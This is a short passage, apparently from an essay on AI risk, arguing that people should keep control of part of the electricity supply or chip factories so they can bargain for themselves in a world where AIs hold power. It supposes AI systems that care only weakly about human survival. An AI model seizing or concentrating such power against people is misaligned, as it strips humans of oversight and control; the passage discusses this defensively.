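People would also need to keep some power of their own. If they controlled part of the electricity supply or the chip factories, they could bargain for themselves instead of relying on an AI to do it. Their wish to survive would then affect the outcome directly, and that wish is much stronger than any preference the AIs are likely to have on their behalf.
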